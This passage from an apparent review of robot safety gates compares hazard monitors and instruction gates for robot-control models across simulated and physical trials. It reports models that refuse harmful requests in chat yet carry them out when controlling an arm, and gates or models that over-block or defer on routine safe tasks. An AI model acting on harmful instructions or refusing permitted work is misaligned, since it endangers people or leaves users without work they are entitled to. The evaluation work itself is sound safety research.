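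The predicted frames help mainly when objects slip or fall. On a separate validation set, they raised balanced accuracy by 7.9 points for these events but only 2.6 for contacts. Shan and colleagues explain that most collisions follow from where the commands send the arm, while a slip or fall is visible only in the outcome.

On a set of 300 questions, Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, while two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, scored 72.5% and 63.3%. This comparison favours Safe-Guard, which had trained on thousands of similar hazards, while the general-purpose models received no examples and no predicted frames. With richer inputs and one example per category, the best general-purpose model scored 81.0%.

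Accurate alarms don't necessarily make a robot safer. The closest rival monitor copies the design in *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026), which uses a separately trained world model to predict whether a grasp will fail before the gripper closes. In tests on a physical robot, the robot paused for five seconds after each alarm and then completed the grasp anyway, so that the researchers could check whether the alarm was right. ContactGuard flagged 22 of the 25 cup grasps that failed and 2 of the 25 that succeeded. This test is a sound measure of the alarms' accuracy, but not of the benefit of acting on them. The design also has no way to complete the task after an abort.

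### Matching the rejection rate

Shan and colleagues therefore ran complete trials in which the robot retreated whenever a gate rejected a chunk. The four simulated tasks were ranking blocks by size, handing an object from one arm to the other, hanging up a mug and stacking two blocks. Safe-Guard had been trained on these tasks, but the scenes were new. Each task had 20 trials in clean scenes and 20 in randomised ones, giving 80 trials of each type across the four tasks.

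Every monitor rejected the same share of chunks as Safe-Guard, because otherwise a monitor that was poor at detecting hazards might look safest just by rejecting the most. The control, rate-matched random rejection, rejected the same share at random. At the other extreme, a perfect detector rejected all the hazardous chunks and no others, whatever share that was.

| | Hazardous trials, randomised | Task success, randomised | Hazardous trials, clean | Task success, clean |
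|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 27.5% | 78.8% | 21.3% | 86.3% |
| Random rejection | 25.0% | 77.5% | 18.8% | 85.0% |
| Safe-Guard without predicted frames | 16.3% | 80.0% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| ContactGuard-style monitor | 15.0% | 81.3% | 11.3% | 87.5% |
| Safe-Guard | 10.0% | 82.5% | 6.3% | 88.8% |
| Perfect detector | 3.8% | 85.0% | 2.5% | 90.0% |

In randomised scenes, the number of trials with a hazard fell from 22 out of 80 to 20 with random rejection and to 8 with Safe-Guard. Safe-Guard therefore lowered the share of hazardous trials by 17.5 percentage points. Random rejection accounts for 2.5 of these points, and the other 15 come from rejecting the right chunks. A difference of two trials could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that random rejection helped at all. The difference of 12 trials between random rejection and Safe-Guard is much harder to explain by chance, especially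 since clean scenes showed a similar difference of 10.

A rough calculation suggests why random rejection barely reduces hazardous trials. In a replay of the chunks, Safe-Guard rejected 82.0% of the hazardous ones and 5.3% of the safe ones. If one chunk in 20 were hazardous, it would reject about 9% of all chunks. A gate that rejected chunks at random at the same rate would stop only about 9% of the hazardous ones. If hazardous trials fell by the same proportion, their share would drop from 27.5% to 25.0%, the share measured in the experiment.

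By the same reasoning, Safe-Guard should have reduced the share to about 5%, but the share was 10%. A likely reason is that the policy may propose another hazardous chunk after a retreat, and the gate may miss that one. If a gate has an independent 82% chance of catching each hazardous chunk, it misses at least one of two such chunks 33% of the time.

The perfect detector left three hazardous trials in randomised scenes, five fewer than Safe-Guard, which shows roughly how much better detection could still achieve with this retreat. In those three trials, the retreat may have caused a hazard or come too late to prevent one. Preventing them would probably require a better fallback.

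The table doesn't give safe success rates, but we can work out limits on them. In clean scenes, Safe-Guard had 71 successes and 5 hazardous trials, so at least 66 trials were safe successes. The plain policy had 17 hazardous trials, so at most 63 of its 80 trials were safe successes. In randomised scenes, Safe-Guard had at least 58 safe successes and the plain policy had at most 58. Safe-Guard therefore didn't avoid hazards by leaving tasks unfinished, unlike many of the filters in earlier sections.

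### A larger run, and the objects that fell

A separate run of 400 trials, 100 for each of the same four tasks, used the same randomised scenes for every system. Hazards occurred in 27.0% of trials with the policy alone, 15.3% with the ContactGuard-style monitor and 10.8% with Safe-Guard, again at equal rejection rates. Safe-Guard's hazard rate rose to 16.8% without predicted frames. It was 14.8% with the frames that the policy predicts while choosing its actions, so the second prediction, made for the finished chunk, lowered the rate by about four percentage points.

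On four tasks that Safe-Guard hadn't trained on, it lowered the share of hazardous trials from 29.8% to 17.3%, while the ContactGuard-style monitor lowered it to 21.0%. Safe-Guard prevented 42% of hazardous trials on these tasks, compared with 60% on familiar ones. Shan and colleagues also retrained it for another world-action model, Fast-WAM-Joint, where the share of hazardous trials fell from 25.8% to 11.3%.

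The larger run also included a conventional collision check, which calculates where the commands will take the arm and tests for overlap with other objects. It had oracle perception and also enforced limits on the joints and the table surface. At the same rejection rate as Safe-Guard, it cut trials with unintended contact from 52 to 11, but trials in which an object slipped or fell only dropped from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut slips and falls to 25. Safe-Guard had 43 hazardous trials in total, which leaves about 18 with contact, so the collision check was probably better at preventing contact.

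A mug can slide off its hook even when the arm's path is clear, so a robot that carries fragile things among obstacles could use both kinds of check.

### The physical arm

For tests on the UR7e arm, Shan and colleagues adapted Safe-Guard with 258 examples from the physical robot. They staged three dangerous situations with 20 layouts each and ran every system on the same layouts. Two observers counted hazards from video without knowing which system was running.

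| | Runs with a hazard |
|---|---|
| Policy alone | 43 of 60 |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard without predicted frames | 13 of 60 |
| Adapted ContactGuard-style monitor | 11 of 60 |
| Safe-Guard | 6 of 60 |

The plain policy's rate is high because the situations were designed to cause accidents. The benefit of adding Safe-Guard is far too large to be due to chance, but 60 runs are too few to show that Safe-Guard is better than the ContactGuard-style monitor.

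In another 60 runs without an obstacle, Safe-Guard raised three false alarms. A gate that avoided hazards merely by retreating often would have retreated often in these runs too. On five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 148 of 200 trials with Safe-Guard and 151 without it.

### Why beating random rejection isn't enough

A gate can beat random rejection and still be worse than no gate, if its false alarms do more harm than its correct alarms prevent. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measures this trade-off for monitors that predict whether a VLA policy will fail its task. In the main analysis, an alarm ends the attempt, and the robot resets and starts again. The paper measures all burdens in resets, and puts the burden of running a typical successful episode at 0.1 resets.

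One of their monitors raises an alarm when the gripper has hardly moved for some time. With a policy called OpenVLA-OFT, which failed in 13.7% of episodes, this monitor caught 88% of the failures. It caught them on average at step 133 of 220, so a correct alarm saved only 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. A false alarm wasted the equivalent of about 1.24 resets, because the robot had to reset and repeat an attempt that would have succeeded. One false alarm therefore cancelled the savings from about 14 correct ones. To avoid a net loss, the monitor could interrupt no more than 1.0% of successful episodes, but it interrupted 7.25%.

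Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues made 15 comparisons between monitors and random alarms raised at the same rate, using several monitors, two policies and different test conditions. The monitors beat the random alarms in 5 comparisons but did not clearly outperform a robot without interventions in any of the 15. A deliberately reversed version of the gripper monitor also beat random alarms in all four of its tests. Timing may explain this, since a reset early in an episode wastes less work than a late one.

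A gate therefore needs to be compared with both the plain policy and random rejection. Safe-Guard did better than both on hazards, with no clear loss of task success. Its false alarms also waste less time than those that trigger a reset, because a short retreat is quicker. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues had the same alarms trigger a short scripted recovery instead of a reset, the extra time lost fell by a factor of 3 to 13. Their calculation counts only lost time, because every failure in their data was a timeout. If an alarm prevents an injury, many more false alarms may be acceptable.

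The rejection rate also has to be measured in the test itself, because a threshold chosen in advance may not produce the intended rate. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one monitor for a 5% false alarm rate, but its rate on new episodes was 26.5%. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting how often a monitor intervenes, along with the success rate and the detector's specification and calibration data.

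### A shield that stopped the robot

*Learning Without Losing Identity* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case of a shield that prevents violations by preventing movement. Its "runtime governance" layer checks each command to a simulated arm against rules about speed, force, the edges of the workspace and a forbidden zone. In the first version, from April, the layer blocked every unsafe action and cut the share of unsafe episodes from 11.8% to zero. A revised version withdraws the claim that the layer provides safety with negligible drawbacks, after the researchers compared the program with its description and found two faults.

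The first fault was the position of the forbidden zone, a 10 cm square at the origin of the coordinate system. The program added an 8 cm margin on every side, and the resulting 26 cm square lay in the middle of the area the arm had to cross. Whenever the gripper was inside this square, the program replaced the entire command with zeros.

The second fault was that the layer never received the gripper's position. It read the position from a data field that the simulator's interface didn't fill, so it used the default value of zero for all three coordinates. That point is inside the forbidden zone, so the layer blocked every action wherever the gripper was. The original test couldn't reveal this because it recorded violations, blocked actions and computing time, but not task success.

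Qin and colleagues then gave the layer the gripper's real position but left the forbidden zone where it was. They ran 50 episodes of each task with the layer on and 50 with it off, and inserted unsafe commands. This time they recorded task success and counted each type of intervention. They also confirmed that the program had obtained the real position on all 25,050 attempts per task.

| Task | Violations, layer off | Violations, layer on | Commands replaced with zeros |
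|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 7,806 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Placing an object | 9,165 | 70 | 97.9% |
| Stacking | 10,072 | 0 | 99.8% |
| Fitting a nut | 8,469 | 152 | 98.0% |
| Sorting three objects | 8,847 | 0 | 100.0% |
| Inserting a peg with two arms | 6,099 | 3,973 | 75.1% |

Violations fell by at least 98% on the five single-arm tasks, largely because the robot barely moved. The robot completed no task with the layer on, but this is weak evidence that the layer had disabled it, because four of the six tasks used untrained policies and the robot succeeded in only one episode without the layer, on the two-arm task. The share of commands replaced with zeros is much stronger evidence.

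Comparing the layer with a gate that rejects commands at random, at the same rate, would also have exposed the problem. A random gate that rejects 100% of commands behaves exactly like a layer that rejects 100%, so the comparison would have shown that violations fell just as much without the layer's rules.

In the two-arm task, the layer checked the position of only the first arm, so it didn't detect when an inserted command drove the second arm out of bounds. It also didn't monitor contact between the arms. Its force rule, nominally a limit of 20 newtons, didn't measure contact force and was in effect a second speed limit.

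Qin and colleagues conclude that two simple checks would have caught the main faults. One confirms that the rules allow a motion known to be good, which would have exposed the misplaced zone. The other confirms that the position the shield receives matches the one the simulator reports.

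## Gates on instructions and plans

A collision filter allows a robot arm to carry a cup of water over a laptop if the arm and cup touch nothing on the way. It doesn't account for the risk that water will spill on the laptop. The request itself can also be unsafe, as when a robot is told to put a knife in a toy basket. The robot can do this without a collision, but a child may later reach in and get cut. To prevent such harms, a gate has to judge what an instruction, plan or motion means, and most gates that do this use a language model.

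### Why the controlling model needs a separate check

Some robots now run directly on general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra, which could in principle refuse harmful requests themselves. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, gave Astra control of a small SO-101 arm and three harmful instructions: to put vitamins in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's platter and a knife in a toy basket. Astra never refused in 15 trials. It completed the task in four and failed in the other 11 only because of poor manipulation. Grover then gave the same model the camera images from the start of each trial and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. It declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones.

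Grover attributes the gap to the control loop, which prompts the model only for the next motion and lets it exit only when the robot can't achieve the goal. The experiment can't confirm this, because the loop was the same in every trial. The check also ran on recorded images, not in a live loop. The gap isn't specific to Astra. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that six models refused 72% of harmful requests in text and 18% in 612 trials on a physical robot.

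### SafeGate's three verdicts

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, which checks a command before a planner turns it into robot code. A language model first lists the hazards, considering the command alone, then adding the scene, and then the person the robot is serving. At each level it looks for physical harm, psychological harm such as fear or loss of privacy, tasks beyond the robot's abilities, and dangerous after-effects, such as an object left where someone could trip over it. The model estimates how severe each hazard is and whether the robot can prevent it. It also lists missing facts and marks the critical ones.

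SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template in a library based on ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots. Each template states the conditions that would prevent that hazard. Finally, fixed rules turn the results into one of three verdicts.

| Verdict | When SafeGate gives it |
|---|---|
| Reject | The robot can't prevent a severe hazard, as with a command to throw a knife at someone |
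| Defer | A critical fact is missing, a hazard has no template, or the model is unsure whether a critical hazard exists or whether the robot can prevent a severe one |
| Authorise | None of the above applies |

Deferring usually means asking the user a question, such as what the bottle contains when the command is to bring someone the bottle from the fridge. If a hazard has no template, the user has to create one first.

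### Task safety contracts

When SafeGate authorises a task, it combines the conditions from the matched templates into a task safety contract. The contract contains invariants, which must hold throughout the task, guards, which must hold before a particular action, and abort conditions, which stop the robot at once. If the task is to move a cup of hot coffee, an invariant could be that the cup stays upright, a guard could require a stable surface under the cup before the gripper opens, and an abort condition could be a child coming within reach.

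The planner receives the contract as text and writes a plan. A program steps through the plan symbolically, tracking facts such as where each object is and which objects are hot, and checks the contract at every step using Z3, a solver for logical constraints. If the planner can't repair a faulty plan within a set number of attempts, SafeGate rejects the task after all. During execution, a monitor checks the guards and abort conditions before each action, and the invariants and abort conditions after it. Any violation halts the robot, and the planner can't override the halt.

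### SafeGate against language models alone

Obi and colleagues tested the three verdicts on 230 written tasks, of which 83 were safe, 100 unsafe and 47 ambiguous. They compared SafeGate with two language models that gave a verdict directly, and with SELP and RoboGuard, which check robot plans against logical rules and can't defer.

| | Safe tasks authorised | Safe tasks deferred | Unsafe tasks authorised | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
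|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 4.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o alone | 51.8% | 48.2% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 12.0% | 79.5% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | not possible | 26.0% | not possible |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | not possible | 39.0% | not possible |

The two language models also authorised no unsafe task, but they deferred on routine requests such as fetching a towel from a shelf. SafeGate uses GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o alone comes from the prompts and rules around the model.

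SafeGate did worse in the last column. The correct verdict on an ambiguous task is to defer, and SafeGate did so far less often than either language model. Obi and colleagues argue that it authorises the ambiguous tasks it can resolve by reasoning, but the benchmark counts these as tasks where the robot should ask. SafeGate also asks fewer questions on safe tasks, so part of its advantage there may come from a general tendency to ask less.

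The evidence for the contracts is much weaker than the evidence for the verdicts. In a further test, SafeGate blocked all 30 simulated scenarios, but all were hazardous, so a gate that blocked everything would have scored the same. Because SafeGate authorised none of them, no contract had to stop a simulated robot. Obi and colleagues also tried the contracts on a physical robot but report only qualitative results.

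### Keep-out regions from a language model

A robot does not have to reject a task if it can do it another way, such as by carrying the water around the laptop. In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn a language model's judgement into limits on the robot's motion. Their filter builds a 3D map of the labelled objects in the scene, then queries GPT-4o about each one, given what the robot is holding. The answers specify where the held object must not go, whether the arm should be cautious near the other object, and whether the gripper may rotate freely.

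If the answer is that water must not go above the laptop, the filter copies the laptop's 3D points, moves the copy up beyond the arm's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both sets of points. The space above the laptop becomes an obstacle, and a barrier-function filter like AEGIS keeps the gripper out of it. To add caution, the filter lowers the permitted approach speed, in one demonstration to a quarter of the usual limit. It penalises rotation but doesn't forbid it, so it can't guarantee the cup stays upright.

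On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the model found 99% of the necessary ones, but only 60% of those it proposed were correct. The other 40% restrict the robot unnecessarily, much like refusing a safe request. When asked for all the constraints at once, the model found only 78% of the necessary ones, and only 29% of those it proposed were correct. Brunke and colleagues adjusted the prompt until it performed well enough on their validation set, so accuracy in new scenes may be lower.

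They then had a person steer a physical arm holding a cup of water near a laptop and books. The arm violated a constraint in 59.4% of time steps without a filter, in 41.9% with a filter that handled only ordinary collisions and joint limits, and in none with the semantic filter. As in the tests of PACS, a violation was a breach of the filter's own rules, so the count would exclude any danger the language model missed.

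The kitchen experiments used diffusion policies for five transport tasks, with five trials each. The dangers were a metal cup in a microwave, a plastic box on a stove, a spray can on a stove, a bottle of water near an egg and a fork near a power strip. The semantic filter kept the arm out of the forbidden regions, while the ordinary filter did not. The results include the barrier function's values but not task success rates. If the instruction is to put the metal cup in the microwave, the filter can only hold the cup outside. It cannot reject the task, so the policy may keep trying.

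### LEASH's task, action and commit gates

*LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) checks both the request and the motion for robots that run on a general-purpose model, which the paper calls the planner. Each of its three gates sends the current camera images and a question to Jev, a fast model that returns a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate approves if the score is above a threshold.

The task gate checks the instruction before planning starts, and it is the only gate that can end a task. The action gate checks each motion or skill that the planner proposes. The commit gate pauses a long skill just before the gripper opens or the arm pours something, because a release that looked safe at the start may no longer be safe. If the action or commit gate rejects a step, the planner must propose an alternative or end the task. Suppose a robot is told to put a cup of water on its coaster,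 and a laptop lies between them. The task gate approves the instruction, the action gate rejects a path over the laptop, the planner proposes a detour, and the commit gate checks the coaster before the gripper lets go.

LEASH also gives the planner and all the gates a written policy of 13 safety rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids. Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on 92 simulated tasks, running each task three times. They counted a run as harmful if it caused harm or would probably have done so without intervention, for example when the arm carried a knife over someone's hand.

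| Planner | Harm, without LEASH | Harm, with LEASH | Safe success, without LEASH | Safe success, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

On a physical arm, five planners each did 13 tasks once. Harmful runs fell from 22 of 65 to 5 of 65. The five remaining harmful runs were all with Grok 4.7, which often controlled the arm badly.

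LEASH sometimes over-blocks, which the averages don't show. In the simulated tasks that required a safer route or grip, LEASH cut Astra's harmful runs from 20 of 63 to none, but safe successes rose only from 36 to 38. Most of the runs it kept from causing harm ended with the task unfinished. In tasks that required remembering something, such as an allergy, Astra caused no harm even without LEASH, and turning LEASH on reduced its safe successes from 30 of 45 runs to 22.

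The models can also be too cautious even without a gate. On the physical robot, the four better planners never moved a cleaver around a hand or passed a knife to a person, with or without LEASH, although Astra usually did both in simulation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the hand, which belonged to a mannequin, with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once.

### What each gate contributes

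Zhu and colleagues didn't run LEASH with individual gates removed, because this would have required thousands more runs. The planners without LEASH also had no safety policy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gates from that of the 13 rules. Running the planner with the rules but without the gates would separate the two effects.

Judging from the logged decisions, the rules seem to matter a great deal. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about 52% of unsafe goals. Astra and Sol still caused no harm on tasks they should have refused, because the planner itself rejected the unsafe goals that the gate let through.

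More than 99.9% of the proposals that the action and commit gates approved from the planners Astra and Sol were safe. These planners rarely proposed anything unsafe, so a gate that approved everything might have scored almost as well. The robot never carried out the rejected proposals, so nobody knows how many of them were safe. With Luna, a weaker planner, at least 25 unsafe actions passed the action gate.

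A call to Jev takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds. For Astra and Sol, LEASH lengthened the average run by only 1.7%, because a run already took about four minutes. The same delay would be far too long for a policy like π0.5, which in Agarwal's tests produced a new action chunk every half second.

### Policies that start without an instruction

A more basic problem is that VLA policies move even without an instruction. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six trained policies an empty instruction in 200 simulated kitchen scenes. The arm moved in every episode, and five of the policies completed some task in 30.5% to 94.0% of episodes. The likely cause is that every training example pairs an instruction with a motion, and none shows the robot waiting.

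A gate that blocks the policy only when the instruction is empty would miss any nonsense produced by a faulty speech recogniser. Given the instruction "xxx", π0.5 completed a task in 173 of 200 episodes.

Jang and colleagues therefore built a start gate that tests whether the instruction affects the policy's actions. Before the arm moves, the policy generates one action chunk for the given instruction and another for an empty one, using the same images and the same random numbers. If the two chunks differ by less than a set threshold, the gate holds the arm still for the whole episode. To set the threshold, they ran each policy repeatedly on the same instruction with different random numbers and measured how much the chunks differed. They used the 95th percentile of these differences as the threshold.

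| Policy | Arm held still, no task given | Success on real instructions, without gate | Success on real instructions, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7, official version | 99–100% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by Jang and colleagues | 98.5–100% | 92.5% | 91.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 96–100% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| Evo-1 | 100% | 92.0% | 87.5% |
| SmolVLA | 100% | 75.5% | 67.5% |
| π0.5 | 66–100% | 96.0% | 73.5% |

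The first column gives the range over an empty instruction, "do something" and "xxx". The gate worked for five policies but not for π0.5, where it let the arm start in 34% of episodes with "xxx" and held it still in 22% of episodes with a real instruction. Many of these real instructions changed π0.5's first chunk by little more than chance would. The wrongly held episodes were concentrated on three tasks, one of which was the task π0.5 most often does when it has no instruction. For that task, the two chunks should be similar even though the request is real.

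The gate only measures whether the words change the motion, so an impossible instruction such as "paint the cabinet red" could pass. Jang and colleagues didn't test the gate on such instructions. Without the gate, the two GR00T policies always moved when given one, and they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of episodes.

Two alternatives that relied on the policy itself did worse. Adding "if no task is given do not move" to the instruction stopped none of the six policies. Fine-tuning GR00T to hold still when it had no task kept it from completing tasks it hadn't been given, but in two of three training runs the arm often drifted more than 5 cm. All three fine-tuned versions still moved in every episode when the instruction named an object that wasn't there.

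### Learned verdicts and the mix of requests

None of these gates can prove that a request is safe. SafeGate's rules always give the same verdict for the same list of hazards, but a language model writes the list. If the model misses a hazard, the rules authorise the task and the contract contains no condition against that hazard. Brunke and colleagues' barrier function likewise protects only the regions that GPT-4o identified, and LEASH compares a learned score with a threshold. The gates' measured error rates also depend on the mix of requests in the test.

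SafeGate was tested on 100 unsafe tasks, 83 safe ones and some ambiguous ones. It rejected or deferred all the unsafe tasks and 6 of the safe ones, so 94% of the tasks it blocked were unsafe, not counting the ambiguous ones. If one request in 1,000 were unsafe in an ordinary home, SafeGate would block about 72 safe requests for every unsafe one at the same rates, and GPT-4o alone would block about 480. *When Robots Say No* (2025) warns that outright refusal can also undermine trust and cooperation.

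How often a gate blocks unsafe requests also depends on the kind of request. RoboGuard authorised 39% of the unsafe written tasks but 28 of the 30 (93%) hazardous simulated scenarios, many of which depended on missing information or on what might happen after the task.

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets the balance by assigning a penalty to each error: 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 2 for asking about an unsafe one. If an instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise unsafe, the expected penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking and 4p for refusing. Executing has the lowest expected penalty when p is above 18/19, or about 95%, and refusing has the lowest when p is below 40%. In between, the robot should ask. An operator who finds questions more annoying can change the penalties, which changes the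 thresholds.

The method needs accurate probabilities. A gate can estimate them by asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the answers. But the ten answers are often unanimous, and the gate then assigns the same probability to every instruction unanimously judged "clear". If that probability is below 95%, the robot executes none of these instructions. For this reason, a gate based on votes alone executed no clear instructions with two of the six model configurations that Derner tested. CATWAY avoids this by combining the votes with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk.

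In text-only tests, CATWAY executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions, the kind Derner had fitted it to, its average cost was significantly lower than that of the simpler methods in all 18 comparisons. In two new settings, a factory cell and a mobile robot, its average cost was significantly lower in only 9 of 18.

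## How manipulation benchmarks score safety and success

Shield studies use different definitions of an unsafe episode. In the earlier cases, a violation could be an obstacle that moved by a millimetre, an arm that moved too fast near a person, or a cup of water that passed over a laptop. Several benchmarks from 2026 each apply one set of criteria to many policies. They test policies without shields, so their results show how much unsafe behaviour a shield would have to prevent. The results also show how much that amount depends on the criteria.

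### What each measure counts

| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle displacement | A chosen object moves too far, such as 1 mm in SafeLIBERO | Contact that doesn't move the object, and damage to anything else |
| Contact | The robot touches something it shouldn't | The difference between a brush and a blow |
| Contact force | The force exceeds a limit | A gentle push that tips a glass over |
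| Bystander disturbance | An object that isn't part of the task moves | Damage without movement, such as a scratch |
| Ordered rule | Steps happen in a forbidden order, such as lifting a jar before closing it | Any hazard that no rule describes |
| Intervention rate | How often the shield changes or refuses an action | Whether the change was large, or needed at all |
| Time to finish | Steps or seconds per episode | Every kind of harm |

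If a robot's forearm slides a glass 20 mm across a table with a force of 5 newtons, it violates a displacement limit but not a force limit of 200 newtons. If the arm hits a fixed shelf with 300 newtons, it violates only the force limit.

Results also depend on whether a study counts episodes or time steps. In LIBERO tasks, *SafeVLA-Bench* found that excessive force typically lasted one control step (a twentieth of a second), while a displaced bystander object typically stayed displaced for 42 steps (about two seconds). The share of unsafe time steps would therefore give far more weight to a nudged object than to a hard knock.

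### Equal rates, different safe success

As with AEGIS, separate success and violation rates don't determine the safe success rate. The table shows two invented systems, each with 100 episodes.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 50 | 25 |
| Unsafe success | 10 | 35 |
| Safe failure | 10 | 35 |
| Unsafe failure | 30 | 5 |
| **All successes** | **60** | **60** |
| **All violations** | **40** | **40** |

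System A mostly causes harm during failed attempts, perhaps by knocking over the object it should pick up, while System B mostly causes harm during successful attempts, perhaps by pushing through clutter. A has twice as many safe successes as B. With a 60% success rate and a 40% violation rate, the safe success rate could be anywhere from 20% (the success rate minus the violation rate) to 60%.

The relationship between task success and safety violations also varies among real policies. Across 18,000 episodes in *SafeVLA-Bench*, 58% of failures and 22% of successes included a violation, a pattern similar to System A's. In *SafeStage*, the published rates imply that the shares were nearly equal, at 69% of failures and 71% of successes. Studies therefore have to measure safe success directly.

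### Rules about the order of events

*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) checks for hazards that depend on what the robot did earlier, such as touching a clean bowl just after touching raw meat. It defines 20 rules in temporal logic for kitchen and tabletop tasks. A program turns each rule into an automaton, as in the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues, but this automaton only monitors the robot and does not intervene. It updates its state 20 times a second using facts from the simulator, such as whether the robot is holding an object.

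An ordinary automaton stays in its failure state after the first violation, so it can't count a second one. SafeManip therefore gives each rule a recovery condition. When the robot meets this condition, the automaton resets and can record further violations.

One rule in SafeManip requires the robot to hold an object steadily until the robot releases it. In standard temporal logic, "until" also requires the release to happen, so an episode that ended with the object still safely in the gripper would break the rule. SafeManip instead uses a weaker "until" that doesn't require a release.

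Huang, Huynh and colleagues ran each policy 50 times per task. On 50 tasks from RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchens, five policies broke at least one rule in 29–42% of episodes, depending on the policy. On 40 LIBERO tasks, seven policies did so in 3–27% of episodes. In the kitchens, the average share of episodes with a violation rose from 12% on tasks that need a single skill to 60% on the longest tasks.

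### Violations per opportunity

Longer tasks give a robot more chances to break a rule. SafeManip accounts for this by dividing the number of violations by the number of events that trigger a rule, such as grasps or releases. If a robot releases 100 objects and five of them fall, the rate is 0.05. On RoboCasa365, the rate rose from about 0.03 on single-skill tasks to 0.075 on the longest ones, so the robot was more likely to break a rule at each opportunity on the longest tasks.

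Huang, Huynh and colleagues also conclude that the most capable policies can be the least safe per opportunity on complex tasks, but the evidence is weak. In the kitchens, policies that succeeded more often had more violations per opportunity (a correlation of 0.66), but this isn't statistically significant with only five policies. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were safer (a correlation of −0.99).

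The measure can also mislead for collisions, because the event that triggers the collision rule is already an unwanted contact. Suppose 10 of one robot's 100 contacts become violations, and 4 of another's 20 do. The second robot causes less than half as many violations, but its rate is twice as high. A shield that prevented many harmless touches could look worse for the same reason. Also reporting violations per episode would show whether violations had actually increased.

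### Idleness that looks like care

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on 200 simulated household tasks with separate rules for safety. In one group of tasks, the robot must close a jar before lifting it. In another, it must take an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything.

In ManiGuard, three policies that had not been trained on the benchmark's tasks committed no violation in 77.7–83.3% of episodes, but they completed the task in at most 1.8%. In half to four-fifths of the safe episodes, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task. ManiGuard therefore also reports the violation rate among "engaged" episodes, in which the arm touches such an object. The overall violation rate is this rate multiplied by the share of all episodes that are engaged.

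| π0.5 | Engaged | Violations among engaged episodes | Violations among all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without fine-tuning | 41% | 54% | 22% |
| With fine-tuning | 84% | 21% | 18% |

Fine-tuning made π0.5 much safer when it acted, but its overall violation rate barely reflects this because it also acted twice as often. SmolVLA's overall violation rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%, although the rate fell among episodes in which it acted.

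Fine-tuning on 40 safe demonstrations of each task raised safe success from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%, depending on the policy, but 6–21% of the successes were still unsafe. In the tasks with a drawer, safe success stayed below 2% for every policy. When Peng and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for π0.5 from 8 to 40 per task, safe success on these tasks didn't steadily improve.

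The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the safety of the demonstrations, because it didn't include fine-tuning on demonstrations that broke the rules. The policies could hardly do the tasks before fine-tuning, so much of the gain probably came from learning the tasks.

Engagement is also a weak test, because a robot that touches a jar and then freezes counts as engaged and safe. SafeManip has a stricter check, called coverage, which compares the rules an episode triggers with those that human demonstrations of the task trigger. A robot that stops early triggers few of the rules that the demonstrations do.

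### Unsafe successes and safety prompts

In one *SafeStage* task, the robot has to put a coffee can on a plate, but a bottle is standing on the can. Moving the can immediately completes the task but makes the bottle fall. The benchmark has 97 tasks, each with a direct but unsafe way to succeed. In 27 of them the robot has to resolve a hazard before it moves the target, in 40 the danger arises during the motion, and in 30 it comes from how the robot leaves the object. After each success, the simulation runs for five more seconds with the arm still, to detect objects that roll away or fall.

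The developers ran four policies 30 times per task with each of three instructions. The first gave only the task, the second added a general request to be safe, and the third described the hazard and the precaution.

| Instruction | Task success | Safe success | Unsafe success | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 33.74% | 9.84% | 23.90% | 69.66% |
| General request for safety | 33.68% | 10.11% | 23.57% | 68.87% |
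| Specific precaution | 22.02% | 5.91% | 16.11% | 71.56% |

With the plain instruction, 71% of successes were unsafe. The developers always put a hazard in the way of the obvious solution, so this figure isn't an estimate for ordinary housework. Policies did worst when they had to deal with something before moving the target, as with the bottle, and violated the safety condition in 92% of those episodes.

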